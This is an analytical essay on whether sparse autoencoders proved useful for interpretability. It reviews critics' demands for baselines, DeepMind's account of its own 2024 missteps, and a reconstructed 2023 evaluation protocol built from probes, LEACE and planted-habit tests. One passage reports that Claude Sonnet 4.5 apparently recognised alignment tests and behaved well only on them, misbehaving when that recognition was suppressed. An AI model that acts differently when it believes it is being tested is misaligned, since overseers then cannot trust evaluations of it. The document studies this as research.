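He thought most published work fell short of this. He searched the 2021 programme of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, for papers with "interpretability" in the title and found four. He judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a very small sample, though he chose them by a rule. He also criticised Anthropic researchers for testing a supposedly more interpretable network by how easily people could form hypotheses about its neurons. Adam Jermyn's blind ratings of latents, published eight months later, were a more careful test, but they too measured whether a person could find an explanation, not whether it was useful.

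Casper wanted tools to help people predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, change that behaviour through targeted edits, or replace part of the model with something simpler. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, built a test of the first use. They planted twelve trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misclassify a picture, in an image model, so they knew the right answers. People then used nine visualisation tools to identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. With any single tool, people succeeded less than half the time on average. They did best with all nine together.

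Casper also warned against holding interpretability research to a lower standard than other work. He thought many people would be thrilled to hear that researchers who study circuits had removed a bias from a network or rediscovered a planted trojan, even though people using other methods had already done such things. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023) that May, he said that if very powerful AI might arrive soon, the field should lean towards engineering applications while still doing some basic science.

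In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Casper's demand was much easier to act on than Segerie's claim, which covers a whole field and its future and couldn't be settled by an experiment on one method.

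A milder version of the demand appeared just after the first autoencoder papers, when Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the field's value in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* In an opening statement, one participant called the field a reasonable bet and endorsed "industrial policy", meaning support for work that seems promising but isn't competitive yet. But they also asked for projects that use interpretability to do something useful and compare the result with other methods, since "we do actually care about the final comparison". They accepted most of the argument for exploring first, but still expected researchers to make the comparison eventually.

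### Doubts about the latents themselves

Some critics also doubted that readable latents were the right thing to look for. Lucius Bushnaq explained why in the comments on the dialogue, using an imaginary model that draws animals. The first half of the model turns a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers, for size, furriness, tail length and so on. The second half draws a shape from those numbers and has no concept of a giraffe. An autoencoder trained on the second half might still find a giraffe latent and an elephant latent, because each animal is a rare and distinctive combination of the fifty numbers. These latents would be easy to read but would misrepresent how the model draws. They also wouldn't show that someone could get a unicorn by setting the fifty numbers by hand.

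The blogger nostalgebraist replied that language models are different because they can do an enormous number of tasks but do roughly one at a time, so it makes sense for them to reuse the same activations for different purposes. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents then can't have a separate one for every animal, and might do better to learn size and furriness. Both arguments are plausible, and looking at more readable latents wouldn't decide between them, since a giraffe latent would look equally good in either case. Changing latents and checking the model's behaviour on unfamiliar requests might show which argument is right.

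Greenblatt raised a related worry in 2024, when Lee Sharkey published his research agenda, Sparsify. Sharkey described sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition and an important part of a roadmap towards useful interpretability. Greenblatt commented that Sparsify seemed to assume that sparse autoencoders "work well at their stated purpose". He thought the evidence for this was unclear and said he would bet against it.

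Greenblatt bet that small improvements to sparse autoencoders would not recover more than 75% of a model's training compute. To measure this, researchers write short, understandable explanations of what some part of the model does, then replace that part's output with predictions based on the explanations. This makes the model worse, so they estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs equally well. If it would take half as much as the original, the explanations recover 50% of the training compute. Gao and colleagues' figure of 10% for GPT-4, published that June, used the same kind of scale but came from an easier test, which used activations rebuilt by the autoencoder instead of predictions from written explanations.

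Greenblatt said that in Sharkey's place he would look for strong results on a measure like this one, or for a downstream task showing that autoencoders worked well enough to build on. He admitted that it was unclear what task would serve this purpose for such an ambitious agenda.

Sharkey conceded that he wasn't fully convinced autoencoders were the final answer, and that much of the agenda read as if progress could come from them. But he thought they were the best tool available for ambitious interpretability, and that scientists often learn by applying imperfect tools. He also pointed out that the agenda included a call for better methods, and that it described the current justification for sparsity as "simply that it appears to work", plus a vague assumption about the data.

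Greenblatt and Sharkey disagreed less than this suggests. Greenblatt called ambitious interpretability a decent bet, even though he put the chance of complete success before AI greatly speeds up research at about 5%. It bothered him that the field had become very large while many people in it seemed to think it was further along than its results showed. In Laudan's terms, he agreed that the method was worth pursuing but objected that people were already treating it as accepted. Sharkey's defence works well for a researcher who uses autoencoders to learn about models, but it is less convincing for a roadmap whose later stages need the autoencoders to be right.

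### Casper's ten predictions

In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper listed ten things the paper might contain and estimated the likelihood of each. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his wording, including the comparisons he wanted.

| Possible result | Casper's probability | Comparison he asked for | In the paper? |
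|---|---|---|---|
| People find the latents readable | 99% | None | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked latents up or down has the expected effect | 95% | None | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | None | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the model through its latents | 20% | LoRA, a standard low-cost fine-tuning method | No |
| Removing abilities that never appeared in the autoencoder's training data | 20% | An autoencoder without sparsity, and distillation | No |
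| Fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in those data | 25% | Screening the data | No |
| Fixing a fault that did not appear in those data | 5% | None named | No |
| Flagging unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | An autoencoder without sparsity | No |
| Training the model to resist disturbances to its latents | 10% | None named | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | A random sample of edits from an earlier model-editing paper | No |

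Casper said in advance that researchers had already done the first three on other models, and that none of them would show that autoencoders could compete with other techniques. Anthropic's paper did those three and none of the rest. He then scored it, adding 1 − p for each result it contained and subtracting p for each one it lacked, where p was his probability. If oᵢ is 1 for a result in the paper and 0 otherwise, the total is

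S = Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The score is the number of results in the paper minus the number Casper expected. He concluded that the paper had under-delivered and that people had somewhat overhyped it.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks. Casper expected one of the seven harder results on average, and the paper had none. But if the seven were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that the paper would have none. A missing experiment also doesn't mean that the method failed at it, because Anthropic may not have tried. The list does show that before the paper appeared, an outsider could name the experiments that would demonstrate practical value and often the baseline each one needed.

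Later that year Casper made eight new predictions, this time about the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Almost all of them explicitly required the method to compete with suitable baselines. Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected in the comments that a "next paper" is an arbitrary unit. His team would probably publish a good result on any one item by itself, and might equally publish a negative result or a paper about something else. He suggested making predictions for a certain date instead. Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 165%, or an average of 1.65 items per paper, which didn't seem crazy to him. But he partly agreed with Shah and promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well. Shah's objection also applies to the May list.

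The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the original ten results by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no". Three had already happened, so "yes" required five of the seven harder results within a year. Achieving four of those seven would have been a major success for the method, but the question would still have resolved "no".

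Casper's later forecasts are better evidence of what critics believed. In the same post as his eight predictions, he discussed a forecasting question that Nanda had publicised, about whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was surprisingly low. He also gave a 60% chance that the next big paper would fix a harmful behaviour about as well as fine-tuning and other standard methods. He had asked for practical tests since early 2023 and expected the method to pass one soon, so his case for testing didn't depend on expecting failure. The poor results that followed weren't obvious in advance, even to him.

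### DeepMind's account of its own mistake

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to agree with much of this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made "significant tactical errors". It thinks it progressed much more slowly than it could have because it measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity when it should have used proxy tasks.

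The team now says that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, until roughly April 2024, it learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. Some work passed basic checks, such as showing that nothing broke when researchers applied the method to frontier models. The team and others also found designs with less error at a given sparsity. But the team didn't know what this improvement meant, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with a given error could do. Zero error would have been ideal but seemed unrealistic.

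The team says it learned far more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable latents would hold up better on out-of-distribution data than an ordinary probe, but its March 2025 experiment on harmful requests suggested that this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. But autoencoders and closely related methods helped researchers discover things they hadn't been looking for, such as latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place, a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, and signs that a model plans ahead. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, and it doubts that it could have been confident of this without the practical tasks.

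A later case supported the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model behaved perfectly on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without an autoencoder. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

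The team is looking back on its own work while arguing for a new approach that looks better if the old one went badly. Its claim that proxy tasks would have made 2024 much more productive is counterfactual, and the team doesn't estimate how much time it lost. Still, people don't usually exaggerate their own mistakes, and the team had access to its own plans and unpublished results. It also thanks Casper, Greenblatt, Marks and Been Kim (a co-author of the 2018 saliency study), among others, for making these points first, and says that Shah was right about many of them "well before we were".

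### Why less error did not mean more use

To see why the team's measure couldn't settle the question, suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of concepts in perpendicular directions of length 1, where concept i has strength aᵢ. If an autoencoder loses a set M of these concepts and rebuilds the rest exactly, its squared error is

‖x − x̂‖² = Σ_{i∈M} aᵢ²

Someone who wants to detect harmful intent needs only one of these strengths. Suppose harmful intent has strength 1 and the squared length of the activations is 100. An autoencoder that loses only harmful intent explains 99% of the squared length but is useless for this task. Another that keeps harmful intent but loses a fifth of everything else explains 80% and detects it perfectly. A team that switched from the second autoencoder to the first would record a large improvement in the percentage explained, even though it could no longer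 detect harmful intent.

The standard training loss also leads autoencoders to drop weak concepts. For a single concept of strength a, rebuilt with strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2, so training removes any concept weaker than λ/2, however important it is. TopK avoids the penalty but can still leave out weak concepts. The DeepMind team notes that larger autoencoders learn concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, so that error contains concepts people might want.

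The measure also only compares autoencoders with one another. Researchers look for the design with the least reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Linear probes and steering directions made from two prompts don't reconstruct anything, so they have no such error to compare. A lower error therefore can't show whether an autoencoder outperforms them.

Reconstruction error is still useful because it is quick to compute and helps engineers check whether a new design trains properly. It also matters for the most ambitious goal, explaining a whole model, because nobody can claim to have done that while a large part of the model's activity remains in the error. The DeepMind team cites this error, which "shows no signs of going away", as a reason to think that the method has made limited progress towards reverse-engineering models. But researchers could learn much less from reconstruction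 error about whether an incomplete autoencoder was useful for anything.

### What the criticism condemns

These critics mostly did not object to small exploratory projects. Casper wrote that exploratory work and toy models were necessary, but complained that they made up most of the field's effort. He wanted researchers to say when they were exploring and to be able to explain how the work might eventually lead to something practical. The DeepMind team still allows limited periods of exploration if they end with an objective check. By these standards, it was acceptable for the small studies of 2023 to start without a practical task.

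The criticism does apply to the scaling and refinement of sparse autoencoders in 2024, the year DeepMind's self-criticism covers. It was reasonable to test whether the method worked on a large model, but that doesn't justify spending months reducing reconstruction error when nobody knew what that error meant in practice.

The right tests may not have been obvious in 2023. The DeepMind team says that much better proxy tasks exist now, because recent models show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising that someone is testing them, and because researchers have become better at training a known hidden goal into a model. Where the available tasks are very poor, the team even advises waiting. Greenblatt was also unsure which task would suit Sharkey's agenda.

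But this excuse applies to only some of the tests. The team changed its mind largely because of results on two tasks, detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data and removing knowledge from a model, and neither depends on behaviour that first appeared in 2025. The idea of planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it was also already known, since Casper and colleagues had done this with image models in February 2023.

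A long-standing sceptic of interpretability, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, and many readers disagreed. Someone who doubts a whole field will be right about any method in it that disappoints, so the comment is weak evidence that people could have foreseen how sparse autoencoders in particular would perform.

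Casper's lists are better evidence of what a well-informed critic had in mind. He named LoRA, distillation, data screening and autoencoders without sparsity as baselines in May 2024, and asked for fine-tuning, unlearning and anomaly detection baselines later that year. Neither list mentions a linear probe, which became the most important comparison. The general demand for baselines was clear by early 2023, and anyone could have acted on it, but choosing the comparison that would matter most was harder, even for the people asking for baselines.

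## What a validation-first protocol would have required in 2023

This protocol is a reconstruction, because nobody in 2023 wrote one for deciding whether sparse autoencoders deserved a large investment. It uses only models, data and methods that existed by December 2023. Later papers appear only to explain why a detail matters. A careful team might have chosen different numerical thresholds.

### A 2023 comparison without autoencoders

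In the summer of 2023, a small project in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers had already run many of the comparisons such a protocol needs. The project's post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, compared several ways of finding the direction that represents a concept in a model's activations. It used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model, and the utility part of ETHICS, a dataset about moral judgements. The utility part had about 13,700 training items and 4,800 test items, each containing two short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting to wear a mask at a pet store is better than forgetting one at a nursing home.

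The participants trained a linear probe on the differences between paired activations. They also computed the difference of class means, the average activation for pleasant scenarios minus the average for unpleasant ones. Other directions came from PCA, from a clustering method, and from subtracting the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love". Random directions served as a control.

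The probe classified about 83% of examples correctly. The Love–Hate direction reached about 78% without any training data. Random directions reached about 60% in later layers, so a score of 65% would have been very weak evidence that a method worked.

To test steering, the participants had the model continue the openings of 500 test scenarios for 40 tokens while they added a direction or its opposite. A separate sentiment classifier then rated which continuation was more positive. Most directions worked, especially in the middle layers, but the probe's direction did much worse than the others in later layers. The participants suspected that the probe relied on accidental patterns in the data, which helped it classify scenarios but had little effect on what the model wrote.

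They also tried to remove the concept by deleting each direction from the activations and training a new classifier on what was left. Deleting the probe's direction made no visible difference. Deleting the class-means direction worked about as well as LEACE, a method for removing concepts that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published in June 2023. Because the best direction for classification was among the worst for removal, testing on only one task could easily have led researchers to choose the wrong method for the other.

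*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) also found that a simple baseline did well on this dataset. A single principal component of an OpenAI embedding model reached 73.7% on the utility test, while BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the entire ETHICS training set.

In 2025, a co-author of the mentoring-programme study commented on DeepMind's post about harmful requests that sparse autoencoders were only just appearing at the time of the study, "so we didn't benchmark them unfortunately". The study's results had come out only as one figure in a larger paper, and the co-author thought they should have received more attention.

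Someone from the project did try a small follow-up in November 2023. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders SAEs* used public dictionaries for two small Pythia models to test whether latents were better than the original activations for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They were consistently worse, and the author didn't go on to test steering or removal. A reader then examined the code and found that in one early layer the same two latents were active on every review and no others ever were, so the classifier there had only two numbers to work with. The test shows that a practical comparison was possible about six weeks after Bricken and colleagues' paper, but its result may reflect those dictionaries more than the method.

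Cunningham and colleagues had also tried a comparison of this kind. The first version of their paper, from September 2023, compared their dictionary with LEACE and class means for concept removal on Pythia-410M, and reported that the dictionary did better. A later version replaced this test with the Alice-and-Bob experiment. One favourable result from a method's own developers wouldn't justify a large investment, but Cunningham and colleagues evidently knew which baselines to use for removal.

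### Stating the claims

A protocol has to turn the hopes of 2023 into claims that could turn out false:

- **Classification:** a probe that uses at most 16 latents is more accurate on unfamiliar data than a linear probe on all the activations.
- **Removal:** switching off a few latents removes a concept with less damage to the model than LEACE.
- **Steering:** adding a latent's direction changes the model's text as intended more reliably than class means or a written instruction.
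- **Discovery:** people who can read the latents find a property planted in the model more often than people who can't.

It would have helped to write down separately whether the latents decompose the activations correctly and whether they are useful, because researchers later disagreed about what the negative results meant. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at classification. He thought such an experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder is. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if probes can do it and latents can't. These positions are compatible because Marks was talking about whether the decomposition is correct, and the reply was about whether the latents are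 useful.

Another commenter on the same post thought the classification test was unfair to autoencoders. Latents are roughly linear functions of the activations and lose some information, so a classifier restricted to a few of them can express only some of the rules available to a linear probe. With plenty of representative training data, the probe should perform better. Latents could plausibly do better only where the training data are scarce or misleading, which is why the classification claim includes unfamiliar data.

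### Choosing models and training dictionaries

The protocol would have needed two models. Pythia-410M is small and already had public dictionaries, so a team could have used it to get the experiments working, but it can do few things that matter for safety. Llama-2-7b-chat can handle the utility scenarios and follows instructions, so the team could have compared using latents with simply asking the model. Nobody had published dictionaries for it, so the team would have had to train its own.

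Testing one layer wouldn't be enough, because Cunningham and colleagues' latents lost their advantage in later layers, and in the utility study steering worked best in the middle of the model. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, so layers 8, 16 and 24 would be a sensible choice.

It was much less clear how long to train. The dictionary in Cunningham and colleagues' Alice-and-Bob experiment was trained on about 7 million activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a far smaller model and found that more data made latents sharper and easier to interpret. A team in 2023 couldn't have known how much data Llama 2 required, so it would have had to check each dictionary before using it.

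Two checks would catch the problems people had already seen. First, replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions should raise perplexity by no more than, say, 20%. One of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries had raised it by 60%. Second, at least 50 latents should be active on some of the task's examples and inactive on others. The early-layer dictionary in the film-review test would have failed this check because its only two active latents were active on every example. If a dictionary failed either check, the team would record the outcome as inconclusive, whatever its latents scored.

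### Designing the tasks

For classification, the team trains on one kind of text and tests on another. It could train on the English utility scenarios and test on French translations, or on versions full of slang and spelling mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues later built tests of this type in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by changing the language of the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, both of which were already possible in 2023.

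The choice of negative examples also matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector for politicians' names. If the negative examples are random words, the detector may only have learned to recognise people. It may respond to anything political, including the name of a party, if the negative examples are all names of other people, so a good dataset needs both kinds.

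Marks suggested a situation in which latents have a better chance. Suppose every professor in a set of short biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained to identify professors may learn to identify men instead, and nothing in its training data can correct this. Someone who can read the latents could exclude those that track gender, even without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. The protocol should include this version and add a baseline that deletes words like "he" and "she" from the text, a simple method that later worked well.

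A DeepMind researcher doubted that people would often face this problem, because anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could also collect better data. That is a good reason to record how long each approach takes, including the time to train the dictionary.

The removal and steering tasks can follow the utility study closely. Removal needs one set of examples to find the direction and another to train the new classifier. When the participants used the same set for both, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a classifier trained on fresh examples could still recover some of the concept.

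To test discovery, one group fine-tunes copies of Llama 2 to have a hidden habit, such as recommending a made-up brand whenever someone mentions cooking. A second group, which doesn't know the habit, has a fixed number of hours to find it. Some of its members can read the autoencoder's latents. The others can only talk to the model and search its fine-tuning data, an approach that was a good baseline when researchers ran a similar game in 2025. This task suits autoencoders best because the investigators have no labelled examples to train a probe.

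### Class means and LEACE

Class means and LEACE are closely related. Let μ₁ be the average of the activations when a concept is present, μ₀ the average when it is absent, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀. A team can classify a text by how far its activations point along δ, or steer the model by adding a multiple of δ. To remove the concept, it subtracts the part of each activation that lies along δ. If the activations x average to zero overall, the edited activations are

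x′ = x − (δᵀx / δᵀδ) δ

This makes the two class averages equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than always making the same prediction, but that some linear probe can if the averages differ.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. The loss used to train a probe is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at that class's average point. If both classes have the same average point, the probe can do no better than if every example were at that point, where it couldn't tell the classes apart.

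Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit that does so while changing the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) LEACE also subtracts a multiple of δ from each activation, and differs from the class-means edit only in how much it subtracts.

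Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, have averages of zero, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 0.8, and the concept shifts only the first, so δ = (2, 0). The class-means edit changes (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE changes it to (0.8x₂, x₂), for a mean squared change of 1.36. LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, which carries no extra information about the concept.

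This guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, a common measure of how often a positive example ranks above a negative one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when examples with and without the concept have the same average score. Suppose that after removal, examples without the concept all score 0, while those with it score 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but an example with the concept outranks one without it 75% of the time. The protocol should therefore judge removal by a newly trained probe's loss, which the theorem covers.

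LEACE is already the smallest linear edit that works, so latents would have to outperform it on some other measure. Editing a latent might do less damage to the model's behaviour, since the smallest edit to the activations isn't necessarily the least damaging. It might also keep working on new kinds of text, where the class averages are different. The team should measure both.

Averages could also have improved the Alice-and-Bob experiment. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) computed a direction for each name by taking the average activation over sentences with that name in the relevant role and subtracting the overall average. Subtracting one name's direction from an activation and adding another's replaces the first name with the second, and the paper used this edit as a standard for judging edits made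 with latents. The model was GPT-2 Small and the task dated from 2022, so Cunningham and colleagues could have done the same. The method takes extra work, because someone has to find out which properties of a sentence the model uses.

### Sparse probing with neurons and latents

A dictionary has thousands of latents, so the classification test needs a rule for choosing a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues had already published one for neurons in May 2023. A *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most *k* neurons. Trying every set to find the best one quickly becomes impractical as *k* grows. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per layer, which gives about 1.4 billion possible sets of three.

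The simplest shortcut is to score each neuron j by how much its average activity aⱼ differs between examples with the concept and examples without it:

sⱼ = | mean of aⱼ with the concept − mean of aⱼ without it |

The researcher keeps the *k* neurons with the highest scores and trains an ordinary probe only on those. In a slower version, the researcher starts with many neurons, trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats until *k* remain. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues could also use an exact algorithm to find the provably best set.

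They applied this to more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. Some concepts needed very few neurons. In one model, the combined activity of three neurons identified the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases. Other concepts were spread across many neurons. Small sets of neurons did poorly at telling true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%.

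Latents could have improved most on neurons for concepts like falsehood. If 16 latents could detect such a concept as well as about 1,000 neurons, that would have been strong evidence that the dictionary had found something not visible in individual neurons. The same method works with latent activations in place of neuron activations. Kantamneni and colleagues later used the same score to choose latents, mostly 16 or 128 at a time.

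Gurnee and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really have the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a latent flags 90% of examples with the concept and 10% of those without it. In a test with 100 of each, precision and recall are both 90%, and so is F1. Now suppose only 100 of 10,000 examples have the concept. The latent still flags 90 of them, but it also flags 990 others, so precision drops to 8% and F1 to about 15%. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 95%, but titles made up less than half of the text it responded to. Most of the rest was section headings. A protocol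 for monitoring should therefore include a test in which the concept is as rare as it would be in use.

### Controls

A random dictionary has the same number of latents as the trained one, but their directions are random and their thresholds are set so that the same number are active. The team must select the random dictionary's best 16 latents by the same rule it uses for the trained one, because among many thousands of random directions a few will fit almost any concept by luck. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control for neurons. They mixed the neurons with a random matrix, picked the most promising of the resulting directions, and found that the original neurons still predicted better.

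The other control is a dictionary trained on a model with random weights, following Bricken and colleagues and earlier work on saliency maps. If its latents classify the text as well as the trained model's latents do, the information was probably in the words themselves. This control makes less sense for steering, because a random model doesn't write anything intelligible.

Steering and removal experiments also need a control for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If a team edits the latents and feeds the rebuilt activations to the model, that error also changes the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back so that only the edit has an effect, as Cunningham and colleagues' formula for the Alice-and-Bob experiment already did. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest making edits of the same size in other directions, to test whether any edit that large would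 have the same effect.

### What existed and what was missing

| Ingredient | First available | Available by December 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, PCA and class means | Before 2020 | Yes |
| ETHICS utility data | 2020 | Yes |
| Alice-and-Bob task with a studied circuit | 2022 | Yes |
| Image models with planted triggers and a test for finding them | February 2023 | Yes |
| Pythia models | April 2023 | Yes |
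| *k*-sparse probing, with code and data | May 2023 | Yes |
| LEACE, with code | June 2023 | Yes |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Public dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Autumn 2023 | Yes |
| Detailed advice on training dictionaries | October 2023 | Yes |
| Public dictionaries for a capable model | 2024 | **Missing** |
| Shared benchmarks for removal, detection and steering | November 2024 to January 2025 | **Missing** |
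| Realistic language models with planted goals | 2025 | **Missing** |

The lack of public dictionaries would have slowed a team down the most in 2023. It would have had to train its own, while Kantamneni and colleagues could download theirs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two collections from 2024 for models with billions of parameters.

Without shared benchmarks, every team had to choose its own tasks and defend them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) and *AxBench* (2025) later provided some. *AxBench* generates labelled data from a list of concept descriptions and uses that data to compare methods for detecting concepts and steering models, with prompting and fine-tuning among the baselines. But a team could run a fair test on a few tasks without a shared benchmark, as the utility study showed.

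The lack of models with planted goals in 2023 would have limited only the discovery task. A team could have used a model that recommends a made-up brand in its cooking advice to test whether latents help people find simple habits. But such a model is a poor substitute for one that hides its goal, so the team would have had to guess whether the result applied to deception.

### Thresholds and a worked test

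Before looking at any test data, the team fixes a margin for each task, which is the smallest advantage over the best baseline that would justify a larger investment. It also computes a 95% confidence interval for the advantage, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The rules are then:

- **Pass:** the measured advantage is at least the margin, and the whole interval is above zero.
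- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the margin.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, or a dictionary that failed its quality checks.

| Task | Main baselines | Test size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification on shifted data | Linear probe, class means, PCA, 16 neurons, prompting | 4,800 examples | 2 percentage points of accuracy |
| Removal | LEACE, class means | 4,800 examples, plus unrelated text | One fifth less damage to the model's predictions, for equal removal |
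| Steering | Class means, PCA, prompting | 2,000 prompts | 5 percentage points more successes, for equally fluent text |
| Discovery | Prompting, searching the training data | 30 attempts per group | 25 percentage points more successes |

Suppose the team tests the classification claim on 4,800 shifted examples. The linear probe gets 4,080 right, or 85%. A probe on 16 latents gets 4,032 right, or 84%. These numbers are invented, but the sample is as large as the ETHICS utility test set. Both classifiers see the same examples, so the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them is right. Say that only the latents are right on n₁ = 264 examples and only the linear probe is right on n₂ = 312. With n = 4,800, the advantage of the latents and its standard error are

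d = (n₁ − n₂) / n = −48 / 4,800 = −1.0 percentage point

SE = √(n₁ + n₂ − (n₁ − n₂)² / n) / n = √(576 − 0.48) / 4,800 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, which runs from about −2 to 0. All of it is below the margin of 2, which rules out an advantage large enough to matter. The latents therefore fail, even though they were only slightly worse than the probe.

With 300 examples, the size of Kantamneni and colleagues' shifted tests, the same difference of −1 point would instead be inconclusive. For example, if only the latents were right on 17 examples and only the probe was right on 20, the interval would run from about −5 to +3 points, which includes advantages above the margin. Kantamneni and colleagues partly made up for small samples by using eight shifted datasets.

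The interval accounts only for chance in which examples were in the test set. Another dictionary trained on the same activations might do better or worse, so the team should train at least three per layer and report all of them. It must also choose the layer, dictionary size and number of latents without looking at the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues choose among methods on separate validation data and only then look at the test score. They warn that trying many autoencoders and keeping the one with the best test score can make the method look better than it is. The team should also give the baselines the same number of attempts. When the test data is shifted, validation examples still resemble the training data and can be a poor guide, so the team should fix one setting for each method in advance.

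With four tasks, there is also up to a 10% chance that latents pass at least one by luck when they are no better than the baselines. Requiring a pass on both Pythia and Llama 2 reduces this to well under 1%. This requirement would be too strict for concepts that the small model doesn't represent, so for those the team could use a second large model instead.

A pass on one task would justify a larger investment in that use of autoencoders. Clear failures on all four would limit the method to small exploratory projects. After an inconclusive result, the team would have to name the defect it wants to fix and set a date for one more attempt.

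Discovery is the hardest task to settle because each data point is a person or a team working for hours. Suppose 8 of 12 groups with latents find the planted habit, compared with 5 of 12 without them. The difference is 25 points, but the confidence interval runs from about −14 to +64. With 30 groups of each kind, 20 successes against 12 would barely pass. A small team in 2023 would therefore have found it hardest to properly run the test that gives autoencoders their best chance. The classification test, where probes have a built-in advantage, needed little more than a public dataset and a trained dictionary.

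## How long the protocol would have taken

Training the probes in this protocol takes very little time. Most of the work would have been preparing fair data, training dictionaries and, for the discovery task, finding participants. Later projects did all of these things, and their timings suggest that a small team could have had a first answer within weeks and a larger team a full answer in about eight months.

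### How long a real comparison took

The best guide to the time needed is the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Two of its five authors led it as equal contributors, while others mentored and advised them. It began in the autumn of 2024 as a two-week sprint in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The first results covered more than 60 datasets and compared latents with five kinds of baseline. The team posted these results, then published the full paper in February 2025, four or five months after the project began.

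During the extra months, the team expanded the collection to 113 datasets, repeated the main results on a second model and built stronger baselines. The paper reached a much more negative conclusion than the post had. So two weeks were enough for a broad comparison, but not for one the team would still stand by in the spring.

The probes needed little computing power. In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training-set sizes across 113 datasets, using five baseline methods with ten settings each. That comes to as many as 113,000 probes, but each was trained on at most 1,024 examples, and most of the methods were standard and fast.

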